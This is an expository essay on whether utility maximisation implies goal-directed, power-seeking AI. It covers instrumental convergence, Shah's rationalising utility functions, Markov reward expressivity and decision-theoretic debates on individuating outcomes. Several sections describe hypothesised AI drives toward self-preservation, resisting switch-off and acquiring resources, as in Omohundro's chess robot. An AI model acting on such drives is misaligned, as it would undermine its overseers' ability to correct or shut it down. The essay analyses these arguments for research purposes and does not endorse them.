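# Utility functions over action histories and the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

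## Utility functions, histories and instrumental convergence

A utility function assigns a number to each thing that might happen, with larger numbers for what counts as better. Economists use utility functions to describe the preferences of people and firms, and AI researchers use them to describe what a machine aims at. An old argument in AI safety relies heavily on them. Several writers have claimed that a sufficiently capable machine, almost whatever its purpose, will have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist interference. Critics answer that any behaviour, purposeful or not, maximises some utility function, so knowing that a machine maximises utility gives its makers almost no information.

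Who is right depends largely on what the utility function scores. It may score how the world ends up, the agent's observations along the way, or those observations together with its actions.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets information back from them. At each time step, the agent chooses one action from a finite set and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, a line of text or the position on a chessboard. The horizon, T, is the number of steps before the process stops. If T is finite and there are finitely many possible observations, there are only finitely many possible sequences of actions and observations, so they can be listed.

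An action-observation history is the complete ordered record of what the agent did and observed up to step T, a₁o₁a₂o₂…. An observation history is the same record without the actions, o₁o₂…. A policy specifies which action the agent takes after each possible history up to that point, including histories that never occur.

Because the surroundings may involve chance, a policy often settles only how probable each history is. The expected utility of a policy π, under a utility function u, is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities:

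EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · u(h), summed over all possible histories h.

Suppose one policy leads to a history worth 10 with probability 0.3 and to a history worth 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 3, higher than that of a policy certain to lead to a history worth 2. An agent maximises expected utility when no other available policy has a higher expected utility than the one it follows, and that policy is then optimal for u. If outcomes are deterministic, each policy leads to exactly one history, and its expected utility is the utility of that history.

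This framework does not specify the agent's aims. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a similar one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), with a decision tree whose branches end in final outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. He grants that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, but it concerns how an agent chooses means and is compatible with any ranking of the outcomes.

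### Three things a utility function can score

For a machine that controls the heating in a house, a utility function over final states might give 1 if the house is at 20 degrees at midnight and 0 otherwise. A function over observation histories could also reward a steady temperature through the evening, since it scores the whole run of thermometer readings. A function over action-observation histories could give different scores to two evenings with identical readings because the machine pressed a disconnected switch in one of them.

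Functions of the first two kinds are outcome-based because they score only what happens in the world, regardless of the actions that led there. A function of the last kind is an action-history utility. It may score every action-observation history separately, so two routes to the same result can differ in value.

We can measure the difference by counting in a deterministic toy world with three steps. At step 1, an agent picks OFF or ON, which turns a screen off or on permanently. At each of steps 2 and 3, it picks 0 or 1. The screen shows the digit the agent has just picked if it is on, and stays blank if it is off. The screen has nothing to show until step 2, so a full screen record consists of what it showed at steps 2 and 3. The final state is what it shows at step 3.

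| What the utility function scores | Possible after ON | Possible after OFF |
|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 0; 1 (two) | blank (one) |
| Screen record | 00; 01; 10; 11 (four) | blank-blank (one) |
| Action sequence | ON-0-0; ON-0-1; ON-1-0; ON-1-1 (four) | OFF-0-0; OFF-0-1; OFF-1-0; OFF-1-1 (four) |

The last row lists only action sequences, for brevity. The actions determine the screen's behaviour, so each sequence corresponds to exactly one action-observation history, and there are as many sequences as histories.

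OFF is a crude stand-in for shutdown. After OFF, the agent can still press keys, but this doesn't change the screen. Only a utility function of the third kind can assign different values to OFF-0-1 and OFF-1-0. ON therefore leaves two possibilities to OFF's one for the first kind of function, four to one for the second, and four to four for the third. These counts determine how many utility functions favour each first move.

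Four examples show what each kind of function can express. The first gives 1 to a final screen showing the digit 1 and 0 to anything else. The action sequences ON-0-1 and ON-1-1 are then equally good, because the digit at step 2 does not affect the final screen. The second gives 1 only to the screen record 01, which makes ON-0-1 better than ON-1-1. The third shows that an outcome-based function can also favour OFF. If the blank screen scores 1 and both digits score 0, the agent should switch the screen off, and its later key presses do not matter. The fourth gives 1 to the action sequence OFF-1-0 and 0 to the other seven. An agent with this function does best by switching the screen off and then pressing 1 and 0, although the keys no longer do anything.

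A utility function over final screens can be turned into one over screen records by giving each record the value of its last screen. That function can then be turned into one over action sequences by giving each sequence the value of the record it produces. The reverse is not always possible. For example, no function over final screens can give the records 01 and 11 different values, because both end on the same screen. In this world, a utility function has three free numbers if it is defined over final screens, five if over screen records, and eight if over action sequences. This extra freedom lets a utility function over action histories fit any behaviour.

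The agent's behaviour in a single run also does not determine its policy here. The agent may have to choose in any of seven situations (one at step 1, two at step 2 and four at step 3), which gives 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, but these produce only eight different courses of events. An observer who watches one run sees three of the seven choices, and sixteen different policies would have produced that same run.

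### Instrumental convergence

The best-known form of the claim that capable machines will tend to protect themselves comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, prevent harm to themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

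*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) presents the argument in two stages. The first is meant to show that advanced systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility. The talk defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and the argument does not depend on the goal or the system's internal design. A system with inconsistent preferences will waste resources. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and never end up better off by their own values. Competitors remove such weaknesses from firms and evolution removes them from animals, but only where a rival is currently exploiting them. A machine that examines and rewrites itself has an incentive to look for every weakness, unless the search would take too many resources, and in the limit it would behave as a rational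 economic agent with a utility function.

The second stage concerns what such an agent would do. Omohundro's example is a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. If it is switched off, it plays no more chess, so actions that allow this have very low utility for it, and it will act to prevent them. It will also want more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) reduces the self-protection argument to one conditional: if a player aims to play good chess and will play none after being switched off, it should try to stay on.

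The conditional is hard to fault, but its first clause assumes a goal about what happens in the world later on. The first stage of the argument does not show that an agent has such a goal. The agent that earns its one point by pressing OFF, then 1, then 0 also maximises a utility function, and it has no reason to leave the screen on.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave instrumental convergence its present name and standard form. He begins from the thesis that intelligence can vary independently of final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. A very intelligent machine might therefore care only about calculating digits of pi, and we could not infer its goals from its intelligence alone. Instrumental convergence would still make its behaviour partly predictable. Bostrom argues that attaining certain instrumental values, which an agent values as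 means, makes success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

On this account, even an agent with a modest goal can seek many resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent will keep checking, and keep acquiring the resources to do so, as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

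Bostrom also attaches conditions to the thesis that summaries tend to omit. His argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Intelligence can also not be worth its drawbacks, as with the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may have nowhere to expand if rivals have already taken the accessible resources. The thesis predicts which means an agent will value, but not the particular acts by which it will pursue them. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, whereas people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

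Later writers group most of these means together as power, the ability to bring about whatever one happens to want. Tarsney notes that survival belongs in this group because a living agent has at least some power to pursue its goals and a dead one has none.

### Two claims inside the thesis

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation joins with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

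Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the case for AI catastrophe, accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the catastrophe argument needs more than Goal Pursuit, because it requires agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Most people pursue some money, but almost nobody pursues control of the world.

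The bank example exposes a real gap between the first claim and the second, but the problem is different for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent's utility function already gives every concern, including fairness, its proper weight. If the robbery lowers expected utility, it does not serve the agent's goal, however useful the money would be for some of its aims. For maximisers, then, the second claim follows from the first if "serves the goal" means "raises expected utility, all costs counted". The argument then depends on the first claim, and in particular on what "a wide range of final goals" means. Tarsney makes that phrase precise by imagining that an agent's utility function over final outcomes is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Something is then a convergent instrumental goal, roughly, if an agent with such a function is more likely than not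 to pursue it. A draw over functions of action-observation histories would also fit the phrase "a wide range of goals", but the set of possible goals would be far larger and stranger.

Thorstad also mentions, without pursuing it, the difficulty that many arguments for the second claim assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them. This assumption is less clear than it looks. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behaviour is consistent with an agent's being coherent, meaning that a utility function can represent its preferences. The agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Omohundro's charge of waste against the driver between Memphis, New York and Chicago fails if the driver's utility function puts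 a high value on going round.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, restates his argument that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviour is not goal-directed. The reply accepts the logic but contends that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Goal-directed behaviour, in the intuitive sense both sides have in mind, is behaviour reliably organised around bringing about certain results. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, offer a sharper notion for trained systems: a policy plans towards goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

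Suppose an engineer wires a machine to press OFF, 1 and 0 in that order, every time. The machine predicts nothing and favours no outcome. Its behaviour is still optimal for the utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence OFF-1-0 and 0 to everything else, just as the chess robot's resistance is optimal for a function that counts games of chess. Both machines maximise expected utility, but only the chess robot will try to protect its power supply. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, it is unclear what we can predict from the fact that an agent maximises utility.

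## How any behaviour can be written as maximising a utility function

The machine wired to press OFF, 1 and 0 maximises a utility function only because somebody wrote the function to fit the machine. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to write such a function for any policy.

The recipe starts from the whole policy, so for every possible history h it is clear which action the agent would take next. Shah then defines a utility for each single step:

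U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so no other policy can get a higher total over the same number of steps. This holds whatever the policy does and whatever the reason for that behaviour.

Applying the recipe to the wired machine requires knowing what it would do in the four situations it never reaches. Suppose it would press 0 in all of them. The sequence OFF-1-0 then scores 3, and each departure from the policy lowers the score by one. OFF-1-1, OFF-0-0 and ON-0-0 each depart once and score 2, while ON-1-1 departs at every step and scores 0.

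Shah's claim that any other policy gets less than the one the function came from is slightly too strong. The sixteen policies that produce the run OFF-1-0 all score 3, so the recipe can single out that run here, but not one policy among those that produce it.

A utility function built from an agent's behaviour in this way is called a rationalising utility function. Because every policy has one, critics raise the triviality objection, which is that saying an agent "maximises utility" is uninformative.

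### Paying for membership in a set of histories

Shah credited the recipe to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who had put the idea to a more hopeful use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, the reward being a number it receives at each step. The paper proposes using human feedback to train one model to predict what the user wants, then using that model to supply the reward for training an agent.

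Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function could remove every unwanted incentive on their list, such as an incentive to resist the off switch or to disable monitoring. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. They argue that if H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all produce histories in H with probability 1. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. They call this example trivial and add that a real reward model might lack the capacity to represent the function, or might not learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

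When the environment involves chance, it is not enough for H to be non-empty. If H contains only histories in which a coin lands heads, no policy can guarantee a history in H. Shah's case avoids this problem because H contains every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, whatever the agent observes. Following the policy therefore always produces a history in H.

Under Shah's function, an agent that departs from the policy at step 1 can still earn reward at step 2, whereas under a reward for membership in H it earns nothing more, provided H contains no continuation of a history in which the agent departed from the policy. One of Leike's co-authors pointed out this difference in a comment on Shah's essay. Shah replied that he had been assuming runs that never end, for which either version works.

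### When an action can end the run

Suppose that OFF now ends the process at once. The policy chooses OFF at step 1 and would press 0 at any later step. Following the policy earns 1, because the run has only one step. An agent that chooses ON earns nothing at step 1, but if it then presses 0 twice, as the policy prescribes after ON, it earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The function was meant to make switching off optimal, but staying on earns more because a longer run has more steps at which the agent can earn 1.

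In general, a run of L′ steps with d departures from the policy earns L′ − d. If following the policy produces a run of L steps, the recipe fails whenever some available run has L′ − d greater than L. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, helps only if it is steep. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, staying on earns γ + γ², which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62.

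One fix is to assign zero utility to every step from the first departure onwards. Another is to assign 0 to each step that follows the behaviour and −1 to each departure, so that extra steps add no utility. The table compares the three rules when OFF ends the run.

| Course of events | Original rule | No pay after first departure | Penalty for each departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | 1 | 1 | 0 |
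| ON-0-0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| ON-0-1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| ON-1-0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| ON-1-1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The repaired function can also be written as a single score for a complete history, which is 1 if the policy prescribes every action in it and 0 otherwise. The policy then has an expected utility of 1, and a policy that departs from it with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.7. Expected utility no longer depends on the length of the run.

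### Randomised policies and constant rewards

So far a policy has meant a rule that fixes one action after each history. Leike and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the rule gives a probability for each possible next action. Suppose an agent in the original three-step screen example tosses a fair coin at step 1, picks OFF on heads and ON on tails, and presses 0 from then on. Its expected utility is

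½ · u(OFF-0-0) + ½ · u(ON-0-0).

If the two utilities differ, the agent would do better by always choosing the option with the higher utility. If they are equal, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always choosing OFF, always choosing ON, or tossing a biased coin. In general, no randomised policy has higher expected utility than the best deterministic policy, because a randomised policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies.

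A utility function can rationalise a policy that randomises by giving 1 to every history the policy could produce and 0 to the rest. But the policy can only tie for best under this function, which leaves out the probabilities that distinguish the policy from the others in the tie. If an agent picks each of three actions at random from two options, all eight possible sequences must have the same utility, so only a constant function fits. An observer who recorded the random numbers could write a function that gives 1 to the actual run and 0 to the others, but only after the run was over.

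Constant functions were already a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) sought to describe all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and they identified the large number of these functions as a key issue.

In the simplest version, reward depends only on the state the agent is in, and the policy's action is called a₁ in every state. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

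(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state under a₁ and under a, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those a leads to. If every state has the same reward c, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), so the difference is zero and every policy satisfies the condition.

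This case also depends on the length of the run. If each step gives a reward of 1 and OFF ends the process, staying on gives a total of 3 and switching off gives 1, so the policies are no longer equal. A reward of zero avoids this. To deal with degeneracy, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that choose, from the functions that fit the observed policy, one that separates it as far as possible from worse policies. In the three-step screen example, Shah's function already ranks the observed run strictly above the other seven.

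### What outcome-based utility can and cannot fit

Shah's recipe depends on a utility function that can score the agent's actions. An outcome-based function gives the same score to any two actions with the same effect. In the three-step screen example, it can therefore make OFF the best first move, but it cannot make the wired machine's presses of 1 and 0 better than any other two presses.

Restricting utility to outcomes does not fully answer the triviality objection. In a deterministic world, every run ends in some final state, and a utility function that assigns 1 to that state and 0 to all others makes the run optimal, though tied with every other run that ends there.

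The restriction excludes more when a single function must account for an agent's choices in several situations. Suppose that, with the screen on, an agent always finishes by pressing the digit that the screen is not showing. For pressing 1 to be strictly better when the screen shows 0, a final screen showing 1 must have higher utility than one showing 0, but for pressing 0 to be strictly better when the screen shows 1, the reverse must hold. No function over final screens can meet both conditions. A function over screen records can, by assigning a utility of 1 to the records 01 and 10 and 0 to all others.

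Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, is a similar case. If each city gives a fixed reward per day, circling averages the three rewards, which is never better than staying in the city with the highest one. If the rewards can vary by date, each city can be assigned the highest reward on the days the driver is due there, which makes circling the best plan.

Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends on the present state, the action, and sometimes the next state, rather than on the whole history. Shah's recipe still works with such a reward if the policy depends only on the present state and the process never ends. The reward is 1 when the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Markov rewards can be insufficient when a designer wants to express something more complicated than one such policy.

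In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. They assume a finite environment and deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They prove that each of the three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

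In the simplest of their examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can make one better than the other, for the same reason that sixteen policies tied in the screen example. Their other main example has two states with two actions in each. A policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states and unacceptable if it takes the same action in both. Suppose the agent passes through each state once, and the rewards for the two actions are x₁ and x₂ in the first state and y₁ and y₂ in the second. The acceptable policies get total rewards of x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones get x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. The two pairs of totals have the same sum, so the two acceptable policies cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies y₁ and y₂ by the same factor. Similarly, no reward can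 express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because the reward at one square would have to depend on the direction the agent took at another.

To check whether such cases are rare, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also give an algorithm that efficiently decides whether a suitable reward exists and returns one if it does. For rankings, the algorithm must require a minimum gap between policies that should not tie, because otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would count as a solution.

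These proofs show limits on Markov rewards, but they do not refute the triviality objection. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. If the state at the second step also recorded the agent's first action, a Markov reward could be higher for choosing a different one. Abel and colleagues leave rewards over whole histories aside, partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length that it is unclear whether an agent could learn such a reward. A designer can also keep the same states but use several reward numbers at each step. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that some reward of this kind can always characterise a set of deterministic policies.

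### Maximising utility without having a goal

Shah built his rationalising function to attack an argument about very capable machines. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Related arguments show that an agent that reasons in any other way follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. According to the argument Shah attacks, people should not expect to spot such mistakes in a much smarter machine, because the machine could notice them too, so they should model it as an expected utility maximiser. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

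Shah accepts all of this except the last step. He argues that the dangers associated with expected utility maximisers belong to agents that are goal-directed or that explicitly maximise a reward. His counterexample is a robot that constantly twitches, which he is happy to think of as a set of motors connected to a random number generator. The robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. If it were, it would have a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Like the wired machine, it has no goal, but its behaviour still maximises a utility function. If it breaks down and stops twitching, its behaviour was optimal for a function that assigns 1 to a breakdown at exactly that moment.

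One might object that a twitching robot is not intelligent, and that the argument was about intelligent machines. Shah replies that a machine could in principle predict the future very accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes without any of this affecting what it does. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but the reason is then a fact about the people who build machines, and it does not follow from any theorem about rational choice. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes his conclusion, but argues for a pressure towards goals rather than a logical entailment.

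Shah makes an exception for a machine that explicitly represents its utility function and maximises it. He expects such a machine to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

Shah applies the same point to the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the others, and its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is only a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense when the error concerns some broad feature of the world that the machine is trying to bring about, so anyone who holds it is already assuming that the machine has a goal.

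In a later comment, Shah argued that a case for advanced AI being dangerous should still work in a universe without chance, where the machine can predict everything. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern gambles, so they don't apply there. That leaves roughly transitivity, which says that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Shah doubts that anyone could show from this alone that a machine would take over the world.

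### Disputes about what the theorems were meant to show

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks the useful question is whether it is a good idea to model a particular system as a maximiser. An observer who learns that the twitching robot maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever it does still cannot predict its next twitch. Fernandez compares this theory to blaming a witch down the street, which is a bad theory of anything. A chess program is different, because the easiest way to predict its next move is usually to ask what one would do in its position to win. He suggests that a system is goal-directed when modelling it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it, which leaves open how to measure efficiency. He expects most systems more intelligent than people to pass this test, but leaves the argument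 for another occasion.

Shah had proposed something similar and saw Fernandez's view as compatible with his own, but he argued that it covers too much to support an argument about danger. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they were pursuing goals, yet they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Another participant replied that a mouse is goal-directed too, and that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. This seems right, but it makes the worry depend on the system's power as well as on whether it has goals.

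A reviewer of Shah's essay agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing Shah was criticising, had claimed that they did. The reviewer read him as instead claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, the theorems show that expected utility maximisation is the correct mathematical model of it. The twitching robot is not a counterexample, because this claim concerns only agents that already have goals. The reviewer admitted that the claim "doesn't buy us much" without further limits on the utility function, and concluded that researchers need better assumptions for studying goal-directed behaviour.

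Shah answered that it mattered little which claim the original author had intended, since readers came away with the stronger one. Neither side thinks the theorems show that an advanced machine will have goals, and both think people are likely to build machines with goals. They disagree mostly about what to do next. The reviewer doubts that AI can be made safe without goal-directed agents, because people may need powerful ones to defend themselves against dangerous ones.

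Another reader objected that nobody had meant to allow utility functions over arbitrary histories, since the usual examples concern states of the world. Shah agreed that restricting utility functions to states of the world makes the argument more interesting, but he pointed out that the restriction rests on an intuition about AI systems and that the theorem holds for either choice of outcomes. He also doubted that the restriction would be enough unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features that people care about.

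## How finely outcomes may be divided in decision theory and ethics

Shah's doubt about how coarse a state of the world must be has an older counterpart in philosophy. Decision theorists disagree about when two results count as the same outcome. If an agent may divide outcomes as finely as it likes, the rules of rational choice rule out no pattern of choices.

Suppose a woman chooses between fruits, two at a time. She takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. Her choices are circular, so they violate transitivity. No utility function over the three fruits fits them, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher one than the cherry, and the cherry a higher one than the apple.

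Now let "a banana chosen over a cherry" and "a banana chosen over an apple" count as different outcomes. She takes the banana when the alternative is a cherry and refuses it when the alternative is an apple. There are now four outcomes, and these numbers fit all three choices:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A banana chosen over a cherry | 3 |
| A cherry | 2 |
| An apple | 1 |
| A banana chosen over an apple | 0 |

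Dividing one fruit was enough. If we divide all three in the same way, there are six outcomes, each available in only one of the three choices, so no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity. Without ties, there are eight ways to choose from the three pairs. Six match a ranking of the fruits and two are circular, but all eight fit a ranking of the six finer outcomes. With four fruits, only 24 of the 64 possible patterns match a ranking of the fruits, but all 64 fit a ranking once every fruit is divided.

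### When is a division legitimate?

Some divisions seem reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest may choose one of two desserts, and her host gets the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices are circular only if we ignore that taking the big apple would leave her host with the small one.

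The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. This divides staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home as a coward last, the same order as in the fruit table.

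But dividing outcomes more finely also makes preferences transitive for people who have no such explanation. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative and of buying Volkswagen when Renault is. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive, like Maurice's.

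This matters most to followers of David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans accept that no single preference is irrational but think reason can still condemn combinations of preferences, such as circular ones. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome argued that this position is unstable because, if a person may divide outcomes without limit, no combination of choices is circular, and the moderate Humean ends up with the extreme view that any pattern of choices is rational.

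Broome's answer is to limit how finely outcomes may be divided. According to Filipović, Broome offers two rules and regards them as essentially the same condition. Under the first, two results are different outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which Broome calls a justifier. The second allows any division but requires a person to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ by a justifier.

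Suppose the woman has no reason to care what else was on offer when she got a banana. The indifference rule then requires the top and bottom rows of the table to have the same utility. But her choices require the top row to have a higher utility than the cherry, the cherry higher than the apple, and the apple higher than the bottom row, so her preferences are circular again. Maurice avoids this circularity if staying at home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes an outcome worse.

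This makes the Humean give up the theory's central claim, because a rule that the woman must be indifferent between two bananas forbids a particular preference, however well it fits with her others. In a 1993 essay that Mamou quotes, Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome's rule also requires someone to decide which differences are justifiers. In a variation that Filipović suggests, Maurice would stay at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to go to them. It is hard to say whether this makes staying at home a worse outcome until we decide whether his feeling is a good enough reason for a preference. If feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings should not. Broome would need a theory of which feelings a rational person may take into account,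 and he cannot derive one from transitivity.

### Preferences that nobody can act on

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) asks whether decision theory could serve as a theory of practical rationality. He hopes it can, because he finds the Humean view attractive, so he needs a way to reconcile Maurice's preferences with the axioms without adopting Broome's limits on desire.

Dreier's solution uses preferences between outcomes that nobody could be asked to choose between. Maurice cannot choose between "home, when the alternative is Rome" and mountaineering, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative is no longer Rome. He can still imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than mountaineering. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity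 requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering, and he is irrational if he doesn't. Dreier would also count his preferences as irrational if he had failed to notice the circle, or had noticed it but did not care about the particular pairing.

In the fruit example, the four outcomes form six pairs. The woman can face a real choice in three of them, and the other three are non-practical. One non-practical pair consists of a banana chosen over a cherry and a banana chosen over an apple. If she says she doesn't care which of these she gets, her preferences are inconsistent, and Dreier can say so without telling her what she ought to care about.

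Mamou objects that the test can fail people who have good reasons for their choices. Mauricette makes the same circular choices as Maurice, but for her the special pairing is between Rome and home. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she would prefer home, when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Dreier could reply that Mauricette divides Rome rather than home, and that the test should use her division. Mamou accepts that the test could cover more pairs, but thinks it unreasonable to make people check so many impossible choices before they can call themselves rational.

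Filipović's more serious objection is that Herb can also have the required non-practical preferences. He may well like "Fiat instead of Renault" better than Volkswagen, and better than "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". Whatever circle a person's choices follow, some set of non-practical preferences would make it consistent. Dreier has shown that transitivity still constrains what goes on in a person's mind, but it no longer constrains the choices an observer can see.

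Mamou proposes that decision theory should begin from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent cannot rescue a set of preferences by adding details afterwards. This doesn't rule out Herb's preferences either, since he cares a great deal about the pairings. Mamou leaves the question of which descriptions are legitimate to a separate theory, and Filipović doubts that such a theory could both respect the agent's own concerns and count Herb as irrational.

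One could also criticise Herb by showing that he will lose money, as Omohundro argued about the driver who circles between three cities. But Maurice can lose money in the same way. He starts with a mountaineering trip, pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and pays again to stay at home. When somebody then offers him mountaineering, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the offer itself has made his situation worse, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the argument was supposed to show that transitive preferences protect against exactly this kind of trading.

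Filipović prefers to divide outcomes coarsely, so that an outcome is something a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. A stolen $100 can still be a different outcome from a gift of $100, because they differ in how the money was obtained, not in what the alternatives were. This makes Herb's preferences circular, but also Maurice's, and Filipović accepts that transitivity is not a requirement of reason in every domain.

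### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still rule out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions. They must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two gambles, and transitive. They must be continuous, so that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry, some gamble between an apple and a cherry is exactly as good to them as the banana. They must also satisfy independence, so that if someone prefers X to Y, they also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

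When chance is not involved, little more than transitivity applies, as Shah noted. The textbook *Decision Theory* says that the theory then requires only that a person pick the option they consider best. Any numbers in the right order will represent their ranking, so the fruit table could have used 100, 5, 4 and −7.

When chance is involved, the sizes of the numbers matter. If an apple is worth 1, a banana 0.5 and a cherry 0, the person is indifferent between getting a banana for certain and tossing a fair coin for an apple or a cherry.

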